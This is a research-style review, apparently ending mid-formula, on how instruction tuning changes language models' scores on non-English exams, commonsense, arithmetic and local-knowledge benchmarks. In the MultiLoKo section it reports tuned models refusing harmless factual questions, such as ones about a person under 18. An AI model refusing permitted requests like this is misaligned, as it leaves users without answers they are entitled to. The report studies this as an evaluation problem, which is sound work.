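# Does instruction tuning help or hurt base language models on non-English reasoning and knowledge tasks?

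## What does instruction tuning change, and how can its effect in other languages be measured?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the preceding text. Developers build these models in stages. Pretraining, by far the longest, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Shorter stages then produce an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat applications, which answers requests. Many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, publish both versions, so researchers can put the same questions to each and compare the scores.

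Comparisons between a base model and its instruction-tuned version are hard to interpret in languages other than English. Most of the data in the later stages of training is English, so nobody can tell in advance whether learning to answer English requests will make a model better or worse in Basque or Swahili. The two versions also respond so differently to testing that the test method alone can produce a gap in scores.

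### From continuing text to answering requests

Pretraining adjusts a network's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in its training text, which is mostly web pages. This objective does not distinguish questions from other text. *From Tokens to Agents*, a guide for researchers, explains that a base model therefore responds to an instruction by continuing the text (Barolo, 2026).

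*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training recipe later developers widely copied. In one example, the team asked both InstructGPT and GPT-3, the base model it was made from, in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments in French, one of them also about time travel. This is a sensible continuation, since the request could easily come from a teacher's list of exercises. InstructGPT wrote the story in French. Given the same request in Swedish, it wrote a story, but mostly in English. The team picked these prompts to illustrate a behaviour, so they show what can happen but not how often.

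Two kinds of training separate the models in that example. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Its data are pairs, a request x and a desired answer y, and the objective is still next-token prediction, with some changes that Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) set out in *Position*, a critique of how researchers test base models. A chat template wraps each pair in special markers, one opening the user's turn and another opening the assistant's, which should occur nowhere in the pretraining text. And only the answer counts towards the loss. The algorithm minimises

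−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

summed over the tokens of the answer, so the network gets practice in producing answers and none in producing requests. InstructGPT's SFT set held about 13,000 prompts, with answers by contractors.

Preference tuning follows. Here people rank answers that the model has produced, which is easier than writing them. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine at a time, and the team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. For any two answers in a ranking the loss is

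−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where y₁ is the answer that people preferred, y₂ is the other one, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO then changed the language model so that its answers earned higher scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the reward model and train on the ranked pairs directly. Developers of reasoning models add reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to problems in mathematics and code. Such a model comes to an arithmetic test with a good deal of extra practice.

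### Why the tuning data is mostly English

InstructGPT's tuning data was over 96% English because most of the prompts came from OpenAI customers, who largely wrote in English, and the contractors were mainly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors were told to skip items they lacked the expertise for, though some used a translation service for simple requests in languages they did not speak.

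Later developers had more money and data, but many started from data that was already public. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes an open model built for 35 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. Its developers gathered public instruction datasets, used several open models to write new answers to part of them, and ended up with about 10.6 million examples. English makes up 60% of these, code, mathematics and science 20%, and all other languages 20%. Spread evenly over 34 languages, that last share would be roughly 0.6% each. A general-purpose developer is unlikely to include a much larger share of other languages without a special effort, since even a project built to be multilingual ended up with this mixture.

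Such mixtures are meant to work through cross-lingual transfer, in which the model uses in one language what it learned in another. The French frog story suggests that the habit of answering transfers at least sometimes, though the Swedish story shows that the model can answer in the wrong language. Neither story tests knowledge or reasoning, where the concern is that training on English answers might damage abilities the base model already had.

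### The alignment tax

This worry is called the alignment tax, meaning a loss of ability on some tasks that comes from making a model helpful or safe. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used the phrase before InstructGPT, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, for a milder intervention. They placed fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before each test item. Small models got worse at writing Python code, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, got better. On Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the conversations slightly lowered scores for models of every size. Changes in how the team formatted the Lambada items affected scores far more than the conversations did.

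Ouyang and colleagues observed the tax while training InstructGPT. After preference tuning, its scores fell on several public tests, including two of reading comprehension and one of translation from French to English. The translation test is the closest this early work comes to measuring performance in another language. With 15 solved examples in the prompt, the largest base model scored 39.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The SFT model scored 35.1 and the PPO model 26.6. BLEU penalizes free translations even when they are correct, so part of the drop may reflect a change of style, but the 13-point difference between the base and PPO models is still large.

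To remedy this, the team mixed ordinary pretraining text back in during PPO, adding a term to the objective that rewards the model for predicting that text well. This brought the translation score back up to 36.8, still below the base model's. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model did not work as well. In trials on the smallest model, even a hundred times the usual penalty did not restore the reading-comprehension scores. The benefit of continued training on the old data suggests catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material.

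These results are old, and GPT-3 is a very weak model by current standards, but they led people to expect that tuning makes a model worse at some tasks. French-to-English translation requires a model only to read French, so it is weak evidence of whether a tuned model can still answer an exam question in French.

### Matched pairs and controlled experiments

Evidence on that question comes in two forms. The more common is a comparison of a matched pair, the base and instruction-tuned releases of one model at one size. These are the models people really use, but they differ in everything the developer did after pretraining: the SFT data, the preference tuning, any reinforcement learning on mathematics, and any undocumented steps. If the tuned version scores five points lower in Hungarian, we can't determine from a matched pair which of these was responsible.

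In a controlled experiment, researchers tune one base model themselves on data they know. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) takes this approach, though it studies beliefs in language models, not languages. Its experiments start from Qwen3-14B Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than the official tuned release, because nobody outside the company could repeat that release's training. The model under study and its control were both tuned on the same 200,000 instruction examples, so that step could not explain a difference between them. In a multilingual experiment, researchers can likewise hold the questions and the training settings fixed and change only the language of the examples. These experiments are less realistic than studies of released models. EuroLLM's tuning set is about fifty times larger than this one, and a loss that appears after a small,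 simple round of SFT need not appear after a developer's full tuning process. It is just as possible that the full process causes a loss that the small round does not.

Both designs assume that a base model has seen little besides plain text, which is no longer true of recent models. Many developers now add a midtraining phase between pretraining and tuning, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the data for this phase often include text in instruction format. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that coding models such as GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next go through midtraining on hundreds of billions of tokens, much of it records of software agents at work.

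The fullest public account is *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model family whose developers release their data as well as their weights. Even the model named Olmo 3 Base was trained on instruction-style data, as part of a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens. About 1% of the mix comes from an SFT dataset made for an earlier model, Tülu 3, and 5% from Flan, an older collection of tasks phrased as instructions. Machine-written questions with answers supply about 14%, and reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before an answer, about 8%. In total, about 28% of the mix resembles something a user might ask an assistant or get back from one. The developers removed the chat markers and joined the messages with blank lines, and they say the aim was to prepare the model for tuning. One ingredient, multiple-choice questions that a model wrote from Reddit threads,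 raised the score on MMLU, a standard English exam of general knowledge, by 3 points in a trial run.

EuroLLM's base model has had similar help. Its later pretraining phases include the training questions of GSM8K, a set of English school arithmetic problems that is also the source of the best-known multilingual arithmetic test. When developers publish less about their training data, outsiders can only guess what it included. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats an old OpenAI model, davinci-002, as a cleaner base model than Llama or Mistral, because nobody can rule out that the newer models were trained on other models' output.

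Chan and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that pretraining text also contains wrong answers and faulty arguments, sometimes on purpose, as when a textbook shows a common mistake, whereas tuning data is selected for good answers only. That seems right, but the difference is one of degree. A small gap between a 2025 base model and its tuned version is weaker evidence about instruction tuning than the same gap in a 2022 pair, because the 2025 base model has already had some of that tuning during pretraining.

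### What a score measures

The scoring method matters at least as much as the choice of models. In likelihood scoring, the tester feeds in a question with each possible answer and records which answer the model gives the highest probability, without having it write anything. Summing the log probabilities of an answer's tokens penalizes long answers, so Ouyang and colleagues averaged over the tokens, while Askell and colleagues used log [P(a | q) / P(a)], which measures how much the question q raises the probability of the answer a. This choice matters in multilingual work because models split most other languages into more tokens than English for the same content.

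Exact match scores answers that the model writes. A program extracts the answer, cleans it up lightly and accepts it only if it equals the reference. This is closer to real use, but it mixes knowledge with the ability to follow a format. Suppose two hypothetical models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but one uses the required format 95% of the time and the other 70%, whether or not the answer is right. They would score 57 and 42 on exact match, and the 15-point gap would come entirely from formatting. Even if the first model could answer only 55 questions, it would still score higher, at about 52. If the original two models were given the same questions with four options each and scored by likelihood, both would get about 70, made up of the 60 they can answer and about 10 correct guesses on the other 40.

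Either kind of model can lose out in such an example. A base model may run on past its answer into a new question. A tuned model may open with a friendly sentence, and because Ouyang and colleagues cut every output at the first line break, that sentence could be all that was scored under their rule. A model that answers a Swedish question correctly but in English, as in the frog story, also gets no credit against a Swedish reference.

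For open questions with many acceptable answers, testers often use another language model as judge. Ouyang and colleagues used specially trained models to mark answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular errors, once for truth and once for informativeness (whether the answer tells the reader anything). Both marks are necessary because a model can avoid false answers by declining to answer. When told to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, the largest PPO model gave true answers 88% of the time but answers both true and informative only 38% of the time. With ordinary question-and-answer prompts, both figures were about 75%. Judge models also make mistakes, which affect the scores in languages they handle poorly.

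Results also depend on whether the prompt contains solved examples (few-shot) or not (zero-shot). Base models rely on the examples to show that an answer should come next and what it should look like. In InstructGPT's own results, people preferred its output to that of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a good few-shot prompt. The losses from preference tuning on public tests were also worst in the few-shot condition. Testing only zero-shot therefore tends to favor the tuned model, while testing only few-shot tends to favor the base model. In multilingual work, researchers must also decide whether to write the instruction and examples in English or in the language of the question.

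Even an identical prompt can put one of the models at a disadvantage. The chat template contains markers that the base model may never have seen, but omitting it means testing the tuned model under conditions that differ from those of its tuning.

Chan and colleagues think the problem is more than one of format. They gave 13 base models thousands of pairs of short arguments to complete. One argument in each pair was valid, such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch, so Sam made dinner." The other reversed the second step, concluding invalidly that Ann had lunch because Sam made dinner. Most of the models completed both arguments the same way, by supplying the name and action missing from the second sentence. On this view, a base model's wrong answer is not evidence of bad reasoning, because the model is trained to produce likely text, whether or not it is correct. Chan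 and colleagues call this the instruction-following confound, and they doubt that few-shot examples remove it, since a model may copy only the examples' surface features.

The experiment included no tuned models, so it cannot show that tuning corrects the fallacy. The paper also acknowledges that base models' scores often track their scores after tuning, although *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* found two such early indicators unreliable for coding agents. On the paper's argument, comparisons of base and tuned models still have value, but a gain after tuning may reflect more ability, more willingness to answer, or both. Provided that the marking did not penalise the tuned model's style, a loss is in one respect easier to interpret, because the tuned model is the one that should be trying to answer.

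The tests fall into four groups. Translated exams, such as the multilingual versions of MMLU, put the same multiple-choice questions into many languages, but much of their content remains American. Locally written questions are composed in the language being tested and ask about local schools, laws or history. Word problems test multi-step arithmetic, and the usual set is MGSM, which contains 250 GSM8K problems translated by hand into ten languages. Questions about misconceptions, such as TruthfulQA's on whether coughing can stop a heart attack, test whether a model repeats them.

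## Do tuned models score higher on translated exams and commonsense tests?

On translated exams and commonsense tests, most tuned models score within a point or two of their base models, and a few score far lower. Instruction tuning usually raises a model's average score on translated suites that include these tests, but most of the gain comes from arithmetic problems and questions about popular misconceptions.

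### Twelve matched pairs in 21 languages

The widest comparison comes from Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*. They translated five English tests into 20 European languages with DeepL, then ran 40 models on the translations and the English originals. The suite is known as EU21. ARC has 1,172 school science questions, and MMLU has 14,042 exam questions on subjects from law to physics. HellaSwag asks which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday scene. TruthfulQA covers misconceptions, and GSM8K covers arithmetic.

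The study was designed to compare models across languages, not to measure the effect of tuning, but its 40 models include twelve usable matched pairs of base and tuned models. Each cell below gives the base model's accuracy, then the tuned model's, in percent, averaged over all 21 languages.

| Model | Average | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7B / BLOOMZ | 28.0 → 28.7 | 31.9 → 31.6 | 35.5 → 35.4 | 25.6 → 30.2 | 46.4 → 46.1 | 1.0 → 0.0 |
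| EuroLLM 1.7B | 33.8 → 35.8 | 46.9 → 48.6 | 48.5 → 49.5 | 25.7 → 26.6 | 44.1 → 46.2 | 3.5 → 8.2 |
| Gemma 7B / 1.1 Instruct | 53.6 → 37.3 | 60.7 → 44.3 | 62.9 → 43.7 | 56.8 → 41.4 | 47.9 → 46.6 | 39.4 → 10.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 36.2 → 37.0 | 44.7 → 44.4 | 48.2 → 45.7 | 36.4 → 37.0 | 43.8 → 47.8 | 7.9 → 10.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.3 → 54.7 | 55.0 → 55.8 | 58.7 → 53.9 | 55.4 → 54.8 | 47.7 → 53.2 | 34.6 → 56.0 |
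| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.2 → 56.2 | 55.4 → 56.3 | 58.8 → 57.9 | 55.6 → 57.6 | 49.5 → 53.2 | 36.5 → 56.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 45.8 → 40.0 | 52.1 → 44.6 | 53.9 → 45.4 | 50.6 → 42.4 | 47.5 → 51.2 | 24.8 → 16.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 45.0 → 48.2 | 51.3 → 53.0 | 53.4 → 53.8 | 50.1 → 49.1 | 47.2 → 54.8 | 23.1 → 30.3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56.2 → 59.8 | 61.5 → 62.1 | 64.1 → 62.4 | 60.2 → 59.5 | 51.3 → 57.7 | 44.1 → 57.1 |
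| Mixtral 8x7B | 55.4 → 59.1 | 60.8 → 62.5 | 63.6 → 64.1 | 61.5 → 60.8 | 48.8 → 60.5 | 42.4 → 47.7 |
| Occiglot 7B | 40.4 → 40.6 | 47.0 → 48.4 | 51.1 → 51.9 | 42.6 → 42.8 | 44.8 → 47.1 | 16.3 → 13.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.2 → 52.8 | 48.1 → 50.6 | 51.9 → 53.0 | 59.3 → 58.4 | 52.7 → 55.3 | 59.2 → 46.8 |

The table leaves out Pharia, a German model, because the version that would serve as its base may itself be tuned.

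The average over the five tests rises in nine of the twelve pairs. TruthfulQA improves in ten pairs, and GSM8K scores change the most, in both directions. On ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU alone, seven pairs gain and five lose, and ten of the twelve change by 1.5 points or less. The overall average can therefore be misleading. Meta's Llama 3 8B gains 4.4 points over all five tests but loses 1.5 over these three. Qwen2 gains slightly on the three, but a large loss on GSM8K lowers its overall average.

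Changes this small deserve little weight. Thellmann and colleagues found that switching versions of the testing software could shift accuracy by as much as one point. Averaging over languages does not remove all the noise, because the 21 translations of ARC contain the same 1,172 questions.

Google's Gemma 7B loses 15 to 19 points on each of the three tests, and the first Mistral 7B loses about 8. Both losses are far too large to be noise. The Gemma result is less certain because the study's list of models links the base entry to a tuned release. The list has the same fault for Mistral Nemo, but that model's two entries have different scores, so the error must be in the link rather than the test.

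Two Mistral releases suggest that how a model is tuned matters more than whether it is tuned. The base models of v0.1 and v0.3 have similar average scores, 45.8% and 45.0%, but the tuned v0.1 scores 5.8 points lower than its base, while the tuned v0.3 scores 3.2 points higher.

Tuning also favours well-resourced languages very slightly. Thellmann and colleagues split the languages at a 1% share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. On ARC, the gap between the two groups widens after tuning in eleven of the twelve pairs and stays the same in the other. The change is below one point in every pair except Gemma, where it is 1.8. English is one of the nine languages in the better-resourced group, so part of the widening may come from English alone.

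The team also checked the translated tests against Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The correlation between a model's average accuracy and its Arena rating ranged from 0.57 in Czech to 0.90 in Polish. But all 17 models were tuned, so the result supports using the tests to rank tuned models against each other, not necessarily to compare a tuned model with its base.

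### Why HellaSwag scores often fall

When a model's average score rises after instruction tuning, HellaSwag is the test on which its score most often falls. In the Germanic languages, which here include English, Llama 3 8B's average over the five tests rises from 55.9% to 61.4%, while its HellaSwag score falls from 67.9% to 63.6%. Arithmetic accounts for 4.8 of the 5.5 points gained. Llama 2 7B's average also rises, from 42.0% to 43.8%, while its HellaSwag score falls from 59.9% to 57.8%. The drop isn't due to English, since Llama 3 loses 4.8 points on HellaSwag in both the Romance and the Slavic languages, slightly more than in the Germanic ones.

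A typical item describes a cartoon with people wandering around and rockets going off, then breaks off after the words "two men". In the four possible endings, the men fight evil robots, throw a shot put, push a child in a speedboat, or smile at the cameraman. The tester scores each ending by likelihood.

Picking the most likely ending is very close to what a base model learns to do in pretraining. Tuning makes the full, orderly sentences of an assistant more probable, and these look nothing like clipped video captions. A tuned model could therefore retain its knowledge of what two men in a cartoon are likely to do, but be worse at predicting how a caption would describe it. Thellmann and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the Llama results.

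A test of this kind also depends heavily on fluent translation. If a translator translates each ending separately, "fight robots of evil" can become a noun phrase in German, "combat robots of evil", which cannot follow "two men". The team avoided this by sending DeepL the opening and the endings together. Some errors remained, and up to 2.3% of the Italian HellaSwag items may contain untranslated or missing text. Base and tuned models took the same translated tests, but nobody has shown that the errors affect their scores equally.

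Five of the twelve pairs gain a little on HellaSwag, so losses there are not inevitable. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (Ali, Fromm and colleagues, 2024) provides a clearer counterexample. It describes a model trained from scratch on all 24 official languages of the European Union. Several researchers worked on both studies, and the Teuken team used EU21 without the arithmetic test. They gave ten solved examples before each HellaSwag question, 25 before each ARC question and five before each MMLU question, which usually suits base models.

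Tuning raised Teuken's HellaSwag score from 61.9% to 66.3% and its ARC score from 55.8% to 59.0%. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 45.3% to 45.4%. The model went through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation, with some of the data translated into German, French and Italian. The HellaSwag gain was similar across languages, at 4.5 points in the six largest and 4.3 in the other fifteen, which include Estonian, Latvian and Slovenian.

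Ali and colleagues also compared the base and tuned versions of Salamandra 7B, another European model, and found nearly the opposite pattern. After tuning, the HellaSwag score stayed at 63.7%, ARC rose by 0.6 points, and MMLU rose from 41.7% to 45.9%. The two European models are the same size and were built for much the same languages, but they improved on different tests. This suggests that tuning does not have a fixed effect on commonsense or exam knowledge.

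### Tuning in the language of the test

Developers released all these pairs themselves, and each chose its own tuning mixture. Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled experiment in *Okapi*. They tuned two old base models with 7 billion parameters, the multilingual BLOOM and Meta's first LLaMA, making a separate copy for each language with data in that language. The study covers 26 languages, including seven South Asian ones with little text on the web, such as Nepali and Kannada. No language in EU21 is as poorly resourced as these.

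The team had ChatGPT translate 158,000 English instructions with answers, most of them machine-written. They trained one set of models with SFT on all 158,000, and the other with SFT on 52,000 followed by preference tuning through reinforcement learning. In place of human judges, ChatGPT ranked competing answers after translating them into English. The reinforcement learning used another 64,000 instructions and changed only the top four layers of the network.

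The table gives average accuracy in percent for the base model, the SFT model, and the preference-tuned model. LLaMA has no row for the low-resource languages because it does not support them.

| Model and language group | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, high-resource (8) | 31.5 / 32.3 / 34.0 | 43.8 / 44.5 / 46.6 | 27.5 / 26.9 / 27.5 |
| BLOOM, medium-resource (11) | 27.7 / 28.0 / 29.8 | 35.7 / 36.9 / 38.9 | 27.1 / 26.7 / 27.1 |
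| BLOOM, low-resource (7) | 25.1 / 24.7 / 25.6 | 30.3 / 31.2 / 32.3 | 26.7 / 26.1 / 26.1 |
| LLaMA, high-resource (6) | 35.1 / 36.5 / 38.7 | 51.4 / 51.2 / 53.7 | 30.1 / 30.4 / 30.9 |
| LLaMA, medium-resource (8) | 32.0 / 34.3 / 36.2 | 42.7 / 44.0 / 46.5 | 29.5 / 29.9 / 30.7 |

Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. BLOOM's MMLU results and its ARC results in low-resource languages are so close to this that they could hardly show a gain or a loss. Lai and colleagues instead argue that the MMLU scores are flat because their instructions exercise basic knowledge rather than the professional subjects MMLU covers. That may be part of the reason, but a model has to know some of the material before tuning can affect how well it uses that knowledge.

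HellaSwag is more informative here. SFT alone made little difference, while the models with preference tuning scored two to four points above their base models in every language group. With InstructGPT, by contrast, preference tuning caused the losses. Lai and colleagues changed far less of the network, which may have limited any losses. However, their results don't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because they report no scores for the models that had only the smaller round of SFT.

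Some of the gain may come from extra text in the target language rather than from instruction tuning itself. On HellaSwag, LLaMA improved most in Slovak, where the base model did worst, rising from 35.9% to 43.6%. It slipped in Catalan, from 49.6% to 49.0%. The tens of thousands of translated examples gave the model more Slovak to learn from, and ordinary Slovak prose might also have helped.

Lai and colleagues also tested BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM that other researchers had tuned on more than 78 million examples adapted from existing language-processing datasets. It averaged 34.7% on HellaSwag, below plain BLOOM's 36.8%. BLOOMZ showed no such loss on EU21. In Spanish, for example, BLOOM scored about 57% on HellaSwag in both studies, but BLOOMZ scored 48.7% in Okapi and 58.2% on EU21. On the Spanish MMLU, BLOOMZ scored 1.8 points below BLOOM in Okapi and 11.9 points above it on EU21.

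The studies used different translations, but this is unlikely to explain their different results, because overall accuracy differed by only about a point when Thellmann and colleagues ran a set of models on both translations. The remaining explanations are the prompts, the scoring, or a mistake in one of the studies. The base model's HellaSwag score barely changed between the studies, while the tuned model's changed by almost ten points. A reader with only one of these studies would draw a wrong or at least unreliable conclusion about BLOOMZ.

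### Newer models and mismatched tests

Most of these pairs are small and dated by 2026 standards. *EuroLLM-22B* has scores for the base and tuned versions of much newer models, including Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and the European model Apertus, but it tests base and tuned models differently. The developers scored base models by likelihood, after three solved examples. Tuned models wrote out their answers, and three other language models judged whether each answer matched the correct one.

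Llama 3.1 8B shows how much the testing method matters. EU21 tested the base and tuned versions the same way, and tuning lowered the model's score by 0.9 points on HellaSwag and raised it by 0.9 on ARC and 2.0 on MMLU. In *EuroLLM-22B*, the model's tuned scores for European languages are 20 points lower than its base scores on HellaSwag, 24 higher on ARC and 16 higher on MMLU. The two suites cover slightly different languages, but that cannot explain differences this large.

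The apparent changes in the newer pairs are just as unreliable. By the same subtraction, Apertus 8B would lose 15 points on HellaSwag and Qwen3 14B would gain 15. We can't tell from these figures whether tuning helped or hurt Apertus, Gemma 3, Qwen3 or EuroLLM-22B. The developers sensibly scored the base models by likelihood, since base models often fail to format a written answer properly, but scoring the tuned models by likelihood as well would have made the pairs comparable.

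*EuroLLM-22B* contains one fair comparison, between older and newer tuned versions of its own models, which started from similar base models and were scored on the same tests. The newer versions were tuned on better answers and much more science, mathematics and code. In the official EU languages, the 22B model's score rose from 61.2% to 65.6% on MMLU and from 80.0% to 84.1% on ARC, but fell from 66.4% to 62.6% on HellaSwag. The 9B model gained 6.5 points on MMLU and 7.2 on ARC, but lost 5.6 on HellaSwag.

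The developers describe the improvements as consistent, but average HellaSwag scores across EU languages fell. Text continuation does not easily explain this decline, because the models wrote their answers and were not scored on the probabilities they gave to captions. Perhaps training on technical questions makes a model better at exams but somewhat worse at guessing what happens next in an ordinary scene. On the English HellaSwag, the 22B model also declined, from 74.3% to 69.7%, but the 9B model improved from 47.2% to 53.0%, a gain about the same size as its average decline across EU languages.

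## Do tuned models recall fewer facts in other languages?

When a model has to write out a fact instead of picking it from a list, the instruction-tuned version usually scores below its base model. In the widest multilingual test of this kind, all four tuned models score 5 to 17 points lower than their base models. Much of this gap probably comes from the way tuned models word their answers. Experiments that remove the effect of wording still find a substantial drop in some models and almost none in others.

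### Locally written questions in 31 languages

Translated exams reveal little about local knowledge, so Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) built *MultiLoKo* to test it. They started from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each of 31 languages. Annotators discarded passages on internationally known subjects, such as YouTube, and kept those on local ones, such as a singer unknown outside Sweden. Native speakers then wrote questions with a single short answer, and two other people answered each question to check for mistakes and ambiguity.

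The scores below come from 250 questions per language, marked by exact match. Each cell gives the base model's figure, then the tuned model's.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Gap between best and worst language (points) | Agreement with English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3 → 27.7 | 39.2 → 40.8 | 46 → 42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.9 → 21.7 | 28.8 → 42.4 | 45 → 40 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.6 → 10.1 | 43.6 → 39.2 | 36 → 21 |
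| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.7 → 2.5 | 28.4 → 8.0 | 40 → 8 |

After instruction tuning, the two Llama models lost about a fifth of their correct answers, Mixtral lost more than half, and Qwen lost almost nine in ten. But on translated exams, the scores for most pairs changed by a point or two.

The gap between languages is informative only alongside the average. Qwen's gap shrinks because the tuned model scores poorly in every language. Its average is 2.5% and its gap is 8 points, so its best language scored below 11%. The smaller Llama is more worrying because its average falls by 5 points while its gap widens by almost 14, which means the loss was very uneven across languages.

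Agreement with English is the share of questions answered correctly in both languages, out of those answered correctly in at least one. It falls in every pair, which could mean that tuning weakens the link between languages, or only that tuned models write more unusable answers. Suppose a model knows exactly the same facts in Hungarian and English, but the marking program rejects the form of half its answers in each language, at random. A quarter of the facts would then count as correct in both languages and three quarters in at least one, so agreement would be 33% instead of 100%.

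Another of the study's measures is more informative about the effect of language. Hupkes and Bogoychev had translators put the local questions into English, then compared each model's scores on the two versions. The larger Llama base model scored 6.4 points higher in the local language than in English, while its tuned version scored only 4.0 points higher. The difference shifted towards English in all four pairs of base and tuned models, by 2 to 4 points, although most of the individual shifts are within the margin of error. On the same questions, then, tuning hurt these models' scores somewhat more in the local language than in English.

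### Refusals, full sentences and missing examples

Hupkes and Bogoychev tested the base and tuned versions of each model under different conditions. They gave base models five solved examples and tuned models none, because people normally use chat models without examples. Both kinds of prompt asked for only a name, number or place, but the tuned models, which had no examples to copy, often didn't answer in that form.

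According to the paper's appendix, some tuned models refused harmless questions, for instance because the question concerned someone under 18. Others answered in full sentences, which fail exact match. For example, a model told to give only a year of birth might reply that Francisco Franco was born in 1936. In Japanese, where an incomplete sentence is impolite, models added the polite verb *desu*. The marking program could remove *desu* and phrases such as "answer is", but it could not reliably extract the one-word answer from a full sentence. Full sentences were also more common in some languages than others, but the researchers found no pattern.

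Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tuned model with no public base version, shows how much this can lower a score. It averaged 26.9% over all the languages but scored 4.8% on the questions written in English, because it kept reasoning at length on those instead of giving an answer. The low score doesn't mean Claude knew less about the English-speaking world than about the rest of it, so Hupkes and Bogoychev left it out of their analysis of transfer. Qwen's 2.5% looks like a similar failure in every language. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't break the failures down by model, but it is hard to believe that tuning erased nearly nine tenths of what a 72-billion-parameter model knew.

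However, Hupkes and Bogoychev also tried more lenient marking, including a rule that accepts any output containing the reference answer, and found no new patterns. If that holds for the four pairs, full sentences cannot explain most of the loss. This is hard to reconcile with the Claude result, because a long answer containing the right name should pass the lenient rule. Refusals would fail under either kind of marking. The researchers also mention cases in which the tuned model gave a different answer altogether, which is consistent with a real loss of recall.

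The extra loss in local languages is harder to attribute to format errors, because tuned models broke the required format most often in English. However, the clean-up program had special rules for English and Japanese, and may have left more faulty answers uncorrected in the other 29 languages. Testing the tuned models with five examples in the prompt would settle much of this. The released prompts for chat models allow such a test, but the published scores do not include one.

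### When the answer is on the page

Samantaray and Jyothi (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Dynamics in BLOOMZ*, studied reading comprehension, and their results give an idea of how much the form of an answer alone can change a score. They gave the model a passage and asked a question whose answer was a short phrase in it, so the model did not have to recall any facts. BLOOMZ is already instruction-tuned, so the study measures only the effect of a little more tuning.

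The extra tuning used only 103 questions in one language at a time and took no more than three minutes, but it changed the results substantially. Training on Russian questions raised the score in Odia, an Indian language with little text online, from 25.9 to 56.4 on a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. Training on Gujarati questions lowered the Gujarati overlap score from 60.8 to 43.7 and exact match from 43.9% to 24.2%, whereas training on Estonian questions raised the Gujarati overlap score from 60.8 to 66.2.

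One of the study's examples shows what the extra tuning changed, since 103 questions in Russian could not have taught the model Odia. Before this tuning, BLOOMZ answered an Odia question about Nikola Tesla with roughly the right word, "showmanship", but wrote part of it in Bengali characters. After training on German questions, it wrote the whole word in Odia script. Samantaray and Jyothi also applied the model's output layer to its intermediate layers, which shows which tokens are most probable at each layer. In the answers that training had corrected, Bengali and Assamese tokens became less probable in the final layers and Odia tokens became more probable.

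The losses came from long answers. Before training on German questions, the model correctly answered "Persia" when it was asked in German where one scholar traced the origins of geology. After training, it answered "Persia, after the end of the Muslim conquest", which may well be more faithful to the passage but doesn't match the reference answer. The training objective may have encouraged longer answers because it covered the passage and the question as well as the answer, so the model mostly practised writing long stretches of prose in the training language.

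Samantaray and Jyothi conclude that tuning a model in a language can harm its performance in that language when answers must be short. Their figures support this for several languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Urdu, where the overlap score fell by 9 to 14 points. But Odia gained 22 points from training on Odia, and Punjabi gained 3 from training on Punjabi. Any of this training could help a model whose main fault was using the wrong script, while a model that already answered well had more to lose from wordiness.

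Exact match in Gujarati fell by almost 20 points even though the prompt contained the answer, so the Llama models' fall of 5 to 7 points on MultiLoKo could come from wording alone.

### Forcing the model to choose

*Multilingual Pretraining and Instruction Tuning Improve Cross-Lingual Knowledge Alignment, But Only Shallowly* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids these problems by restricting the models' output. The software allowed them to produce only one of the listed options, so they couldn't refuse or ramble. Base and tuned models received the same prompt with one solved example. The models were of the LLaMA and LLaMA 2 generation, which are now of historical interest.

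The CLiKA framework divides "knowledge alignment" between languages into three levels. Performance measures whether a model scores equally well in each language, and consistency measures whether it gives the same answers in each. Conductivity, the most demanding level, measures whether the model can use a fact it learned only in one language when working in another.

For performance on facts, the team wrote multiple-choice questions about which region a city belongs to and when famous people were born or died. They drew the cities and people evenly from countries speaking ten languages, with one exception (there are no historical figures for Hebrew), and asked every question in all ten. They then re-scaled each accuracy A as

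RA = max(A − Aᵣ, 0) / max(A₉ − Aᵣ, 0),

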